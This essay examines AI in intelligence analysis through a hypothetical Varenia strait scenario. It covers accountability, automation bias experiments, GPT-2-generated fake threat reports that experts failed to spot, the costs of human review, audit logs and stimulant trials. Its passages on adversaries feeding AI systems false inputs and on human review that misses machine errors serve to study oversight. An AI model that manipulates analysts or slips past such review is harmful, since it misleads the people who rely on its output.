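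Suppose a joint team of officers and AI plants stories to convince Varenia's navy minister that closing the strait would fail. A week later, the same team has to assess whether the closure is still likely. If it writes "unlikely", it is also reporting that its own operation worked. The CIA has long run covert operations as well as analysing events, and analysts who know about an operation can take its effects into account. Defenders of the plan could cite both points, but these support telling analysts about operations, not having one team do both jobs. The ethical oversight that Grunspan and colleagues promise would not help much, because even a perfectly ethical operation gives the team a stake in the answer.

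Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull in Britain, argues in an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that the analyst's role is shifting towards finding the machine's errors. He wants agencies to keep a testable log of every stage of an assessment, and analysts to state their confidence in the model, the prompt and the output as well as in the underlying intelligence. All of this takes people, so he expects no saving of labour in the short to medium term.

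Dover gives no measurements, and the answer probably varies by task. If an analyst needs five minutes to read each of 40 dockyard reports, reading them all takes 200 minutes. Checking the citations in a 20-sentence summary at three minutes per sentence takes 60 minutes, saving more than two hours. But if she also wants to know what the summary left out, she has to read all 40 reports anyway, and checking the citations adds an hour. Finding errors may not remain a human job either, since software already does some of it.

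### Ability and new knowledge

People who want humans to keep doing analysis often argue that humans are better at it. The forecasting contests have already weakened that argument for public questions. A more basic version is that a language model can rearrange the patterns in existing text but can't generate new knowledge. Some people cite models' own answers as support, but these are poor evidence because a model's description of itself depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

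Mathematics is a better test, because a model cannot have copied a proof from its training text if nobody had proved the conjecture before. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines in which removing any one line never cuts off one part from another. It states that in every such network one can choose loops that together use each line exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon as saying that the problem had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short.

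A month earlier, Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, had reported on another correct AI result, this one on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician known for his many open questions. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* describes as among the deepest unsolved questions in mathematics. That claim needs more caution than the Erdős result. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, writes that OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, but that the controversy over it and the human research behind it raise the question of what counts as an AI discovery.

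The statement that AI cannot generate new knowledge looks false even without the September claim, because a correct proof of an open conjecture is something nobody knew before. The model may have only recombined known methods, but mathematicians and analysts do a great deal of that too.

It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to intelligence work. A mathematical conjecture is exact, other people can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Even within mathematics, AI's successes may be uneven. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), its greatest successes have been on Erdős's problems, and mathematicians are studying what makes those problems unusual.

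Whether Varenia will close the strait may also depend on something the president has told only his brother. Neither a model nor an analyst can deduce that from a million messages if none of them contains any trace of it. A case officer can go and ask the brother, but no person or machine working at a desk can. Ability is therefore a weak basis for a lasting promise that people will do the judging. As systems improve, agencies that base the promise on ability will have to abandon it for one task after another.

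### Accountability

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, gave a different reason for keeping people in charge. According to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, she told an Amazon Web Services conference that AI speeds up processing, then asked, "who is taking on the risk or deciding the intent and making the decisions?"

That question would remain even if the leak software improved until it wrongly accused only one employee in a thousand. In an agency of 40,000 people, that is still 40 innocent employees, each of whom can fairly ask who decided to suspect them and why. Calder learns very little from being told, "The software ranked you second." A manager can make the investigator explain himself, overrule him or take him off the case. The agency can replace a program but can't hold it accountable in that way, and the program's supplier may know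 nothing about the case.

A person can be accountable for a decision without doing most of the work behind it. A minister answers for thousands of decisions made by civil servants, and for that she needs the power to stop a decision and enough information to explain it. The investigator could let software do nearly all the searching and still be accountable for opening the case, provided he understood the evidence and had time to refuse. If he has to approve 200 cases a day, he will get the blame for decisions he didn't really make.

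*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies similar reasoning to software. At its lowest level, the user makes the plans and most of the decisions, and the agent acts only when asked. The paper recommends this level for high-stakes expert work, where a mistake would be serious or the user's absence could raise problems of accountability. Such an agent would leave the user to decide whether the clerk's report is more reliable than an intercepted call. To do that, it would have to notice that the choice requires judgement and stop, and the paper treats noticing this reliably as an open problem. If the agent misses it and chooses a source itself, there may be nobody who can answer for the choice.

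By contrast, Grunspan and colleagues propose teams that would make decisions within their mission without referring them upwards, while AI managed the flow of information between teams. This might be much faster. But if an operation went wrong, a supervisor would have to work out which team had made the decision, what information it had used, and whether a person had chosen to send it that information.

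Accountability doesn't weaken as systems improve, but it depends on law and custom, so governments can give it up. They will be more tempted to do so if a rival's systems act in minutes while a human decision takes a day.

### Access to human sources

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. AI makes technical collection cheaper for everyone, including opponents. High-quality satellite pictures were once available only to countries with space programmes, but some are now free online, and anyone can order commercial images that show detail down to about 30 centimetres. When every country has good pictures, an agency gains its advantage by learning what they can't show, such as a leader's intentions or data on a computer with no outside connection.

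He compares this with betting on horse races. In the 1980s, gamblers who adopted statistical models made enormous profits from those who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models, so the odds reflect them, and the remaining advantage comes from insight that the models lack. The analogy assumes that AI won't learn to supply that insight too.

Mulligan, a former case officer, defends his old profession but also describes how AI makes it harder. Cameras can record an officer's route to a hiding place, and software can search the footage years later for odd behaviour. An officer may give himself away by setting down a paper cup too carefully because it has a memory card glued inside. The agency may therefore recruit fewer sources even as each becomes more valuable. Mulligan accepts this because his argument concerns the value of one more source, not the total number. He also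 assumes that people will still have access to some secrets and that AI causes no catastrophe.

His argument shows that agencies will need human sources for as long as people know things that computers don't, but it doesn't fully show that the officer who handles them must be human. Dover calls source handling a uniquely human relationship that language models do not yet replace. But persuasion is a core part of it, and Mulligan notes that AI already rivals people at persuasion in narrow settings. He recommends that officers rehearse their pitches with a secure model, and suggests using an AI officer for first contact with walk-ins, strangers who arrive offering information and are often frauds or dangerous.

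The dockyard clerk may still want to deal with a person, because he is risking his life on a promise that the CIA will get his family out, and he may want to see the officer who makes it. That preference depends on what sources trust, which could change, especially if some come to find software more discreet. Calder might likewise tell an investigator something she would not type into a form.

None of this protects the analyst's job, because once an officer has written down what the clerk said, a machine can read the report as easily as she can.

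### Resistance to deception

Opponents can also feed AI systems false information. Dover writes that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation, and that the field has no mature way to prevent it. Mulligan gives the example of a country that uses AI to make ten fake phone calls for every real call worth intercepting. Any one call then has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9 per cent, of being real. Suppose a human source inside the ministry vouches for 90 per cent of the real calls and 5 per cent of the fakes. If she vouches for a call, the odds that it is real rise 18-fold, from 1:10 to 18:10, a probability of about 64 per cent.

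That is a strong argument for having a source in the ministry. It is a weaker argument for having people analyse the calls, because software could do the same arithmetic. People are also not especially hard to fool. Mulligan mentions faked audio and video that have defrauded sophisticated businesses, and the fraudulent sources he warns about can now support their stories with convincing photographs. Software may help catch some of these sources. He cites a model that used faces and eye movements to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

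AI can also tailor a message to the person who receives it. Mulligan treats such a message as the sum of a part that reflects the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and notes that the listener receives only the total. In a simple statistical version, if the two parts vary independently around zero, the best weight to give the message is

weight = Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(persuasion))

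where Var, the variance, measures how widely each part varies from one message to the next. If the variances are equal, the listener should give the message half the weight that she would give an honest one. If the variance of the persuasive part is nine times as large, she should give it only a tenth. A person who finds the message moving may fail to make that correction. Software might make it more consistently, but an opponent can tailor messages to software too.

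The better reason to keep people involved is that they tend to make different mistakes from AI. An opponent who gets hold of the same model can test many false reports on it and send the one that works, but has no copy of the analyst to test them on. Mulligan makes a similar point about the routes officers take to lose anyone following them. AI can plan a route, but the other side can use the same tools to predict it, so he wants officers to add their own idiosyncratic judgement.

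Using several different models or adding a little randomness could provide some of the same protection. Whether people remain worth including depends on how quickly attackers and defenders improve, which nobody can know in advance. Human judgement protects against the machine's errors only while it stays independent. An analyst who starts from the machine's summary will probably repeat its mistakes, so an agency that wants this protection would have some analysts read the clerk's original reports before the summary.

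## Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

People should be able to catch many of an AI system's factual mistakes by comparing its output with its sources, but this takes a lot of time, and researchers have rarely measured how well people do it. Most of the promises agencies make about AI nevertheless depend on human review, in which a person checks the machine's output before anyone uses it or passes it on. Two large experiments have tested how people respond to a machine's advice in a national-security setting, but the task was to identify aircraft, which is very different from reading reports about the Saren Strait.

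### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two groups. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when a summary falsely states that Orlo commands the minelayers and the analyst copies the statement into her draft. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. If a filter drops the call about the cancelled June holiday, the analyst has no output to check. The paper also cites research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Her manager may therefore worry less about a missed call than about a false sentence, even if the missed call does more damage.

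People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes cases of too much trust. Two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and partly because the crews' established practice was to use the automatic settings. Simply telling analysts to be suspicious of AI would make mistakes like the one on the Vincennes more likely.

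Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

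If individuals follow the same curve as they learn, a short briefing on AI could move an analyst from mild distrust to too much trust. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't show that this happens.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken recommendation and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

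That is encouraging, but the two groups were surveyed at different times. Horowitz and Kahn had published their results by June 2023, so the public answered at least 22 months before the cadets did. Chatbots became familiar to nearly everyone in that time, which may explain some of the cadets' advantage. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were also volunteers filling in a 12-minute survey, with no backlog and no manager waiting for a draft.

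The result counts against an assumption in the earlier study. Horowitz and Kahn had studied the general public partly because they saw no reason military personnel would identify aircraft differently. If cadets differ that much from the public, trained analysts may differ from both.

People may become worse at catching mistakes as their tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old assistant gets 10 of 100 summaries wrong and a wary analyst catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. A new assistant gets only 5 wrong, but the analyst has relaxed and catches just one, so 4 get through. The analyst is still better off with the new assistant, but by much less than its accuracy suggests, and any error it makes is more likely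 to reach the policymaker.

Horowitz and Kahn describe research by Chong and colleagues in which people who doubted themselves relied more on AI and often blamed themselves for its failures. That would be a particular problem for new analysts, who have good reason to doubt themselves and whose offices may ask them to check the summaries.

### Ten experts and the fabricated threat reports

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested people on machine-written text. They further trained GPT-2, a small and already dated OpenAI language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a real report and had it write the rest.

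The results were plausible but wrong. One described APT41, a Chinese state hacking group, as based in Moscow. Another named a real website quiz plugin but gave the wrong version number and kind of attack.

Ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters from American defence contractors, with an average of 15 years' experience, judged the reports. Each read 28 real and 28 fabricated ones and labelled them true or false. Nobody saw both a real report and the fake made from its first sentence. Together they made 560 judgements:

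| | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 206 | 74 |
| Fabricated reports | 220 | 60 |

The experts accepted 79 per cent of the fabricated reports and 74 per cent of the real ones. They were right 266 times out of 560, or 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. (The text of the paper gives their accuracy as 36.8 per cent, but its own table does not support that figure.)

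Ranade and colleagues did not let the experts use search engines or any other outside source. Hardly anyone remembers which version of a quiz plugin has which flaw, but a reviewer with access to the database of software flaws could have checked that case in a minute. The study therefore shows that experts can't reliably recognise false reports just by reading them, but it provides little evidence about how well they would do if they could consult outside sources.

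The fakes that the experts caught tended to contain more linguistic errors. Models now write much more fluently than GPT-2 did and mostly avoid such errors, so reading for style would probably work even less well today.

Palmieri and colleagues rely heavily on this experiment in their July 2026 survey. They rate its evidence as strong in a table of risks, but also warn that a study of ten people doesn't generalise. The warning seems more sensible than the rating, although their use of the study is understandable given how little other evidence they found.

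More broadly, the survey found that researchers often propose human review but hardly ever test it. Palmieri and colleagues found proposals for human oversight in five of nine areas of work, but validation in less than one, presumably a fraction because they gave partial credit for partial tests. None of the papers on AI agents tested oversight with real evidence. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collecting information, and only four with human review.

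One of those four suggests why review might go badly. Its ten threat-intelligence professionals rated their experience in the field at a median of 4 out of 5 but their familiarity with language models at only 2. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to them, they may know just enough about AI to trust it too much. But they named hallucinations and the difficulty of verifying output as the main barriers to using the models, which suggests their trust isn't blind.

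### What checking costs

Suppose an assistant summarises 400 reports about Varenia and gets 20 of the summaries, or 5 per cent, wrong. The rate is invented but plausible, since the only open-source intelligence system in the survey with a measured hallucination rate had a factual accuracy of 92 per cent. If an analyst needs six minutes to check each summary against its sources, checking all 400 takes her 40 hours, a full working week.

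She might check a random tenth instead. That takes 4 hours and finds 2 errors on average, even if she never misses one in the summaries she checks. Each error has a 9 in 10 chance of falling outside her sample, so the chance that she misses all 20 is roughly

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The exact figure, which allows for sampling without replacement, is 11.5 per cent. If she notices only half of the errors in front of her, the results get worse:

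| Method | Hours | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 400 perfectly | 40 | 20 | 0% |
| Check a random 40 perfectly | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Check a random 40, noticing half the errors | 4 | 1 | 35% |

She could also read all 400 summaries quickly without opening the sources. At the ten experts' rates, she would reject about 4 of the 20 wrong summaries and about 100 of the 380 correct ones. She may know Varenia better than the experts knew quiz plugins, but a false summary that fits her expectations would still be hard to spot.

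A random sample gives a rough estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. If a sample of 40 contains 2 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 per cent. If it contains none, the rate could still be 7 per cent. Combining several weeks' samples would narrow the range, as long as the supplier had not changed the model in that time.

To protect a particular assessment, she should check the summaries that matter most to it. If her key judgement about the strait depends on 15 of the summaries, she can check those in an hour and a half. She might find one error or none, but any error would matter. The other 385 could still contain something that would have changed her mind, so she would also want to check a random sample of them.

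Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the tools save. They wrote the report for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They also cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. At eight hours a day, 45 days is 360 hours, enough to check nine batches of 400 summaries. An analyst who checks a full batch every week would use up those 360 hours by early March.

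Agencies may still be right to use AI for some of their reading. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use it could breach the British standard that assessments be comprehensive, because people working alone also miss connections. A fair test would count the errors analysts make with AI and without it.

### Framing, mentoring and dissent

Even the full 40 hours of checking would miss some of AI's effects. In June 2026 an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence officers, argued that generative AI affects analysts' thinking before they reach a conclusion. An assistant influences how they frame a problem and which options they consider, much as a colleague might, but unlike most colleagues it can do this at every stage of the work and for every analyst in the building.

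Suppose the analyst asks, "How will Varenia close the strait?" The assistant describes mines, patrol boats and coastal missiles. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the answer, because every sentence is accurate. But the question assumed that Varenia would close the strait, and the answer left out an easier option, in which Varenia merely announces that it has laid mines and lets insurers deter ships from passing.

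The professor worries that a junior analyst who takes her draft to an assistant has fewer of the exchanges with senior colleagues that teach her to judge evidence. Analysts may also dissent less, because a model tends to offer the most common interpretation. If twenty analysts consult the same model, their agreement may look like independent support for a view when it partly comes from the model. Managers also have to review reasoning that is partly machine-generated, and a busy analyst may choose between the machine's arguments instead of forming her own.

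She supports this mostly with theory about how people think together with their tools. The effects are plausible, but their size matters, and she doesn't measure it. A shy junior analyst might ask an assistant many questions she would never have asked her manager, and learn more as a result. An assistant can also produce a dissenting case, but somebody has to think to ask for one.

Loss of skill would make all of these problems worse. Hughes and colleagues point out that an analyst needs more knowledge of the subject than the model has to recognise an irrelevant answer, and that she may not have it. If she learned the subject by reading reports, and the assistant now reads them for her, each year of use could leave her less able to check it. SCSP's workshop participants had the same worry about triage, and RAND advised the Air Force to plan against loss of skill.

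None of this is direct evidence that intelligence analysts have lost skill through using AI. The West Point survey took 12 minutes, and Ranade and colleagues tested each expert once, so neither study could have detected a decline. An agency could find out by giving one group of new analysts an assistant for a year, withholding it from a similar group, and then asking both to assess the same unfamiliar cases without it.

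Even a clear decline in analysts' skills would not settle whether to use the tools. Few people mind that accountants are worse at long division than they used to be. An analyst's lost skill matters if she still has to check the machine's work or may have to do without the machine. Both are true now. Agencies promise that people will check, and export controls threatened the NSA's use of one company's models as recently as June.

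The professor makes five recommendations to intelligence leaders:

1. Require analysts to distinguish AI contributions from human ones and to describe the prompts they used.
2. Reinforce human-centred tradecraft through dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured analytic techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that tools don't push everyone towards the same answer.
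4. Train analysts to recognise the limits of AI, including hallucination, bias and overconfidence.
5. Create audit logs, validation steps and reviews that examine when machine-derived judgements led to mistakes.

The second is weaker than it sounds, because tests of structured techniques have been discouraging. A named colleague who argues that Varenia is bluffing may help more than another table. The fourth has some support from the West Point result, but the training would need to go well beyond an introductory briefing. It should probably include practice with wrong output, so that analysts discover which errors they miss.

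### Labels and logs

Labeling which parts the machine wrote and which the analyst wrote can help a reviewer decide what to check first. If the analyst wrote the paragraph on the clerk and an assistant wrote the one on naval exercises, her manager can start with the sources for the naval exercises. Seeing the prompt is often more useful than seeing the label. A manager who reads "How will Varenia close the strait?" can ask how the answer would change if the question were whether Varenia will close it.

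Labels lose this value once every paragraph has one. They also don't correct errors, and their wording can mislead. Horowitz and Kahn found that people's reliance on an aid depended partly on whether it was described as highly or less competent. A border labeled "AI-generated, validated system" might therefore increase automation bias. A better label would give the system's error rate on similar material, if the agency knows it.

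The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence programme, proposes logging each analytic judgement as structured data when an analyst makes it. The log would record how reliable she thought a source was, how much weight she gave its report, and which action by the system brought the report to her attention. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards. Once the outcome was known, software could score her judgement, for example with the Brier score, and trace a mistake to a particular source or weighting.

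For Varenia, the log might show that the analyst rated the clerk reliable on 3 May and gave his report twice the weight of the satellite images. If the clerk turned out to be a fraud, the analyst could use the log to find every judgement that relied on him.

The practitioners acknowledge that their system doesn't in itself make analysts more accurate and that they have yet to show a long track record. Their claim that it makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time in history is less careful, since Mandel and Barnes had already scored more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts without such a system. The system would add a record of the steps behind each forecast.

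They also argue that a model's explanation of its reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached a conclusion, so the log should record what the software actually did. Their trust in the human half of the log seems a little generous, because people also invent tidy reasons for judgements they reached by instinct. Recording the judgement before the outcome is known prevents hindsight from changing it but doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one.

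A log helps most after someone has noticed a problem. An office could also test the reviewers by planting ten summaries with known errors in each batch, recording how many the reviewer caught, and removing all ten before anyone used them. This would cost very little and would show what share of errors reviewers catch, which nearly all of the research leaves out.

### Second models and first impressions

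A second model can help an analyst choose which summaries to check when there isn't time to check them all. Suppose it compares each of the 400 summaries with its sources and flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones, plus 19 correct ones by mistake. The analyst can check the 31 flagged summaries in just over three hours and find 12 errors. Checking a random tenth of the summaries would take four hours and find 2 errors on average.

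The benefit shrinks if both models tend to miss the same errors. If the second model flagged only 4 of the 20 wrong summaries, the analyst would still find more errors per hour than by checking a random sample. But 16 wrong summaries would remain, and she might trust them more because two models had passed them.

Some evidence suggests that automatic checking helps. Palmieri and colleagues describe a method called Verify-and-Edit, which splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks them against outside sources and revises those that fail. It improved the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5 and 5.9 per cent on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The gain was modest, and nobody was planting false sources in these tests. The survey also cites a study of 48 professional open-source communities on Twitter, which classed about 9 per cent of their content as misinformation. A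 second model that checks a claim against such material may confirm a falsehood.

Participants in the CETaS research suggested having one AI system challenge another's conclusions. The tournament results on combining forecasts make this promising, provided that the models are good and each works separately. A model that is given another's answer may build on any mistakes in it.

Writing down a view before seeing the machine's answer is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first piece of information influences later judgement too much. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI report that predicts an imminent attack and keeps officials alarmed after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. An analyst who first wrote "closure unlikely, about 30 per cent" at least has something to compare with the assistant's 75 per cent.

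Answering before seeing the machine's advice doesn't prevent every mistake. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and some people still switched to a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues didn't describe a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from their results whether answering first reduced the number of mistakes. The procedure does make each switch visible, and an office could use its records to find out whether analysts' estimates tend to get better or worse after they consult the machine.

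Writing a view first also takes time, which makes sense for a key judgement but would defeat the purpose of having an assistant summarise 400 reports. The method works only if the analyst has read some of the evidence herself, because otherwise her first view may be little more than a guess.

### Telling readers that AI was used

The CETaS study looked most closely at what happens when a policymaker learns that AI contributed to an assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, commissioned it with GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise that gave 16 senior officials a fictional threat to an election and outputs from an invented but plausible AI system.

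The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with output that nobody could explain, and they wanted other evidence to support it. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would generally have used its findings to start an inquiry, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

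Officials who scrutinize AI output more closely do not necessarily judge it better. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it, and one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." If the AI was right, someone that unsure might have ignored a good warning. The exercise measured how comfortable officials felt, not whether disclosure improved their decisions. They also knew researchers were watching, and officials who have since used chatbots for years may react differently.

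Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a finished assessment would usually need to say only that AI had been used. The analyst would still be responsible for examining the system's error rates and allowing for them in her judgement. If AI had played only a minor part, such as helping to corroborate a source, mentioning it might overload readers with unnecessary information. Details about a particular tool could also lead readers to give that tool more weight and discard other sources. Hughes and colleagues recommend common guidance on when to disclose AI use, technical details on request, and short optional briefings before major decisions.

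They also propose that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help determine the wording of the assessment. A single rating would be convenient for a minister with ten minutes to read, but analysts would have to keep the separate figures. A system that misses one minelayer in five could receive the same rating as one that reports minelayers that aren't there, although the two problems call for different responses.

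When a judgement depends on AI, saying only that AI was used is probably not enough. For Varenia, a policymaker would learn more from two sentences: "Software found the objects on the piers and identified them as mines. An analyst examined the images and agreed, but did not examine the other piers."

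## Do cognitive enhancers improve an analyst's thinking?

The cognitive enhancers that researchers have tested probably do little for a well-rested analyst, though some may help a good deal after a night without sleep. A cognitive enhancer is a drug, a form of brain stimulation or a device that a healthy person uses to raise mental performance. Enhancers have an obvious appeal for analysts who must check hundreds of machine-written summaries with the same care. But the main trials tested soldiers, pilots, students, chess players and volunteers from the general public, and none measured whether participants wrote better assessments.

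### Tired people and rested people

Suppose the analyst for Varenia normally notices 80 per cent of the errors in a batch of summaries, but only 50 per cent after a night without sleep. A pill that raises her to 70 per cent after such a night has restored most of what she lost. If the same pill leaves her at 80 per cent on a day when she has slept, it hasn't enhanced her normal performance. Its maker could still truthfully advertise a 40 per cent improvement, because 70 is 40 per cent more than 50.

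There is fairly good evidence that cognitive enhancers can restore tired people's performance, at least in simple alertness. Researchers usually measure this with a vigilance task, in which a person watches a screen and presses a button as soon as a signal appears. In the randomised trial *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, crew members had significantly fewer lapses of attention on modafinil or caffeine than on a placebo. Modafinil, a prescription drug for narcolepsy and other disorders that cause excessive sleepiness, did clearly better than caffeine only at the eight-hour mark, so coffee might work nearly as well for most of a night shift.

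*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which 11 military student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once on two 200 mg doses of modafinil and once on a placebo. Modafinil made them less sleepy and improved their vigilance at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. The size of each pilot's benefit was also very consistent in the unadjusted reaction times, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect consistency). If that held in a larger group, a service could find out in advance who benefits from the drug, but 11 people are too few to rely on.

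*Sleep deprivation*, a June 2026 review, cites research in which 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in working memory (the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it) after 36 hours without sleep. The review also warns that repeated doses may not keep performance from declining as sleep loss continues, and could make people overconfident in their abilities. An earlier review, *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (2022), likewise reports that repeated doses did not prevent the decline.

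Overconfidence might do more harm in an analyst than in someone pressing a button. If she feels sharp at 4 a.m., she may decide she doesn't need to reread the dockyard clerk's report, and nobody will notice until something goes wrong. The vigilance trials also provide little evidence about whether a drug restores her ability to judge if the clerk is lying. The results probably do apply to an officer who monitors incoming messages overnight, because her job is quite like the pilots' task. For a key judgement, an agency can usually find another analyst who has slept.

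### How the drugs and the current may work

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals into the gap between them, then reabsorb much of what they released. Modafinil blocks reabsorption of one of these chemicals, dopamine, so more of it stays in the gap. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), a review of so-called smart drugs, modafinil also indirectly raises levels of several other chemicals, including serotonin, histamine and orexin, and lowers levels of GABA, which generally quietens nerve cells. With so many changes at once, it is hard to say which of them keeps people alert.

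Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and noradrenaline. Amphetamines do this too, and make nerve cells release more of each. Doctors prescribe both kinds of drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Some of the benefit may come from increased motivation. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (2025) describes research by Nora Volkow and colleagues in which people on methylphenidate found monotonous tasks, such as mathematical exercises, more interesting. An analyst with 400 summaries to check might be more likely to finish them on the drug, but not necessarily better at spotting errors.

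Transcranial direct-current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak electric current, often about 2 milliamps, through the scalp. Many researchers think the current makes nerve cells near the positive electrode slightly more likely to fire. They hope people will learn a skill faster if they practise it during stimulation, so most research on enhancing healthy people combines tDCS with training.

### The US Army's trial in rested soldiers

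Before 2021 the military had little good evidence about stimulants in rested people. In *Cognition enhancement by modafinil*, Kelley, Webb and colleagues (2012) looked for trials relevant to military use and found only three that met their criteria, all on modafinil. Together, the trials showed a relatively weak benefit on some aspects of mental performance in rested adults. Their main finding was that little research existed on the short-term and long-term effects of such drugs in healthy adults.

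Amanda Kelley then led a trial at the Army's aeromedical laboratory in Alabama, which she, Goldie and colleagues described in *Enhancing Operational Performance In Healthy Rested Soldiers with Pharmacological Stimulants* (2021). The researchers enrolled 27 male soldiers aged 21 to 40 and analysed the results of 25. Each man had to sleep for at least six hours and avoid caffeine for at least 16 hours before a session. On three separate days he swallowed a capsule containing 200 mg of modafinil, 10 mg of mixed amphetamine salts (the drug sold as Adderall) or a placebo, in random order. Neither he nor the researchers knew which it was. Testing began two hours after he took the capsule.

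The soldiers took four tests of attention and memory and did two simulated military tasks. For one of these they fired a modified rifle at 40 targets on a screen. For the other they followed a 12-minute virtual patrol in Afghanistan while stepping on and off a low platform, reported signs of roadside bombs, and pulled a trigger whenever they heard a tone. Other tests measured impulsiveness, mood, sleepiness and attitudes to risk. These are the main average results:

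| Measure | Placebo | Modafinil | Amphetamine salts | Clear difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention, fast version (reaction time) | 433 ms | 421 ms | 428 ms | modafinil |
| Sustained attention, slow version (reaction time) | 536 ms | 509 ms | 512 ms | modafinil |
| Shifting attention (reaction time) | 1,106 ms | 1,146 ms | 1,072 ms | amphetamine salts |
| Marksmanship (shots per second) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | amphetamine salts |
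| Change in fatigue score | +0.62 | +0.19 | −0.24 | amphetamine salts |
| Danger-seeking score | 47.2 | 45.6 | 49.3 | neither |

Neither drug had a clear effect on the remaining two mental tests, on reactions during the patrol or on the two tests of impulsiveness.

The only improvement on modafinil was in sustained attention, and it came mostly from the man with the lowest abstract reasoning score, who reacted about 200 milliseconds faster on the drug. When the researchers excluded him, the effect weakened but did not disappear. Kelley and colleagues concluded that, overall, the results did not support 200 mg of modafinil as an enhancer for healthy, rested soldiers.

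The amphetamine salts improved marksmanship by about 3 per cent. At the average rates in the table, a soldier would fire 40 shots in 40.8 seconds instead of 42.1. The researchers write that the men fired faster without losing accuracy, and the number of misses did not differ significantly between the drugs. But they define the measure in one place as accurate shots per second and in another as shots per second, so it is unclear how much the result reflects accuracy. They also say that a gain of this size may not matter in practice.

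The paper reports a shift towards thrill-seeking on the amphetamine salts and says that, if real, this alone might outweigh any benefit. The figures support a more cautious reading. The men's danger-seeking scores were significantly higher on the amphetamine salts than on modafinil, but the placebo score lay between the two and did not differ significantly from either. So the amphetamine salts may have made the men slightly keener on danger, or modafinil may have made them slightly less keen. The questionnaire also asked which risky activities the men would like, which is quite different from how boldly an analyst would state a likelihood.

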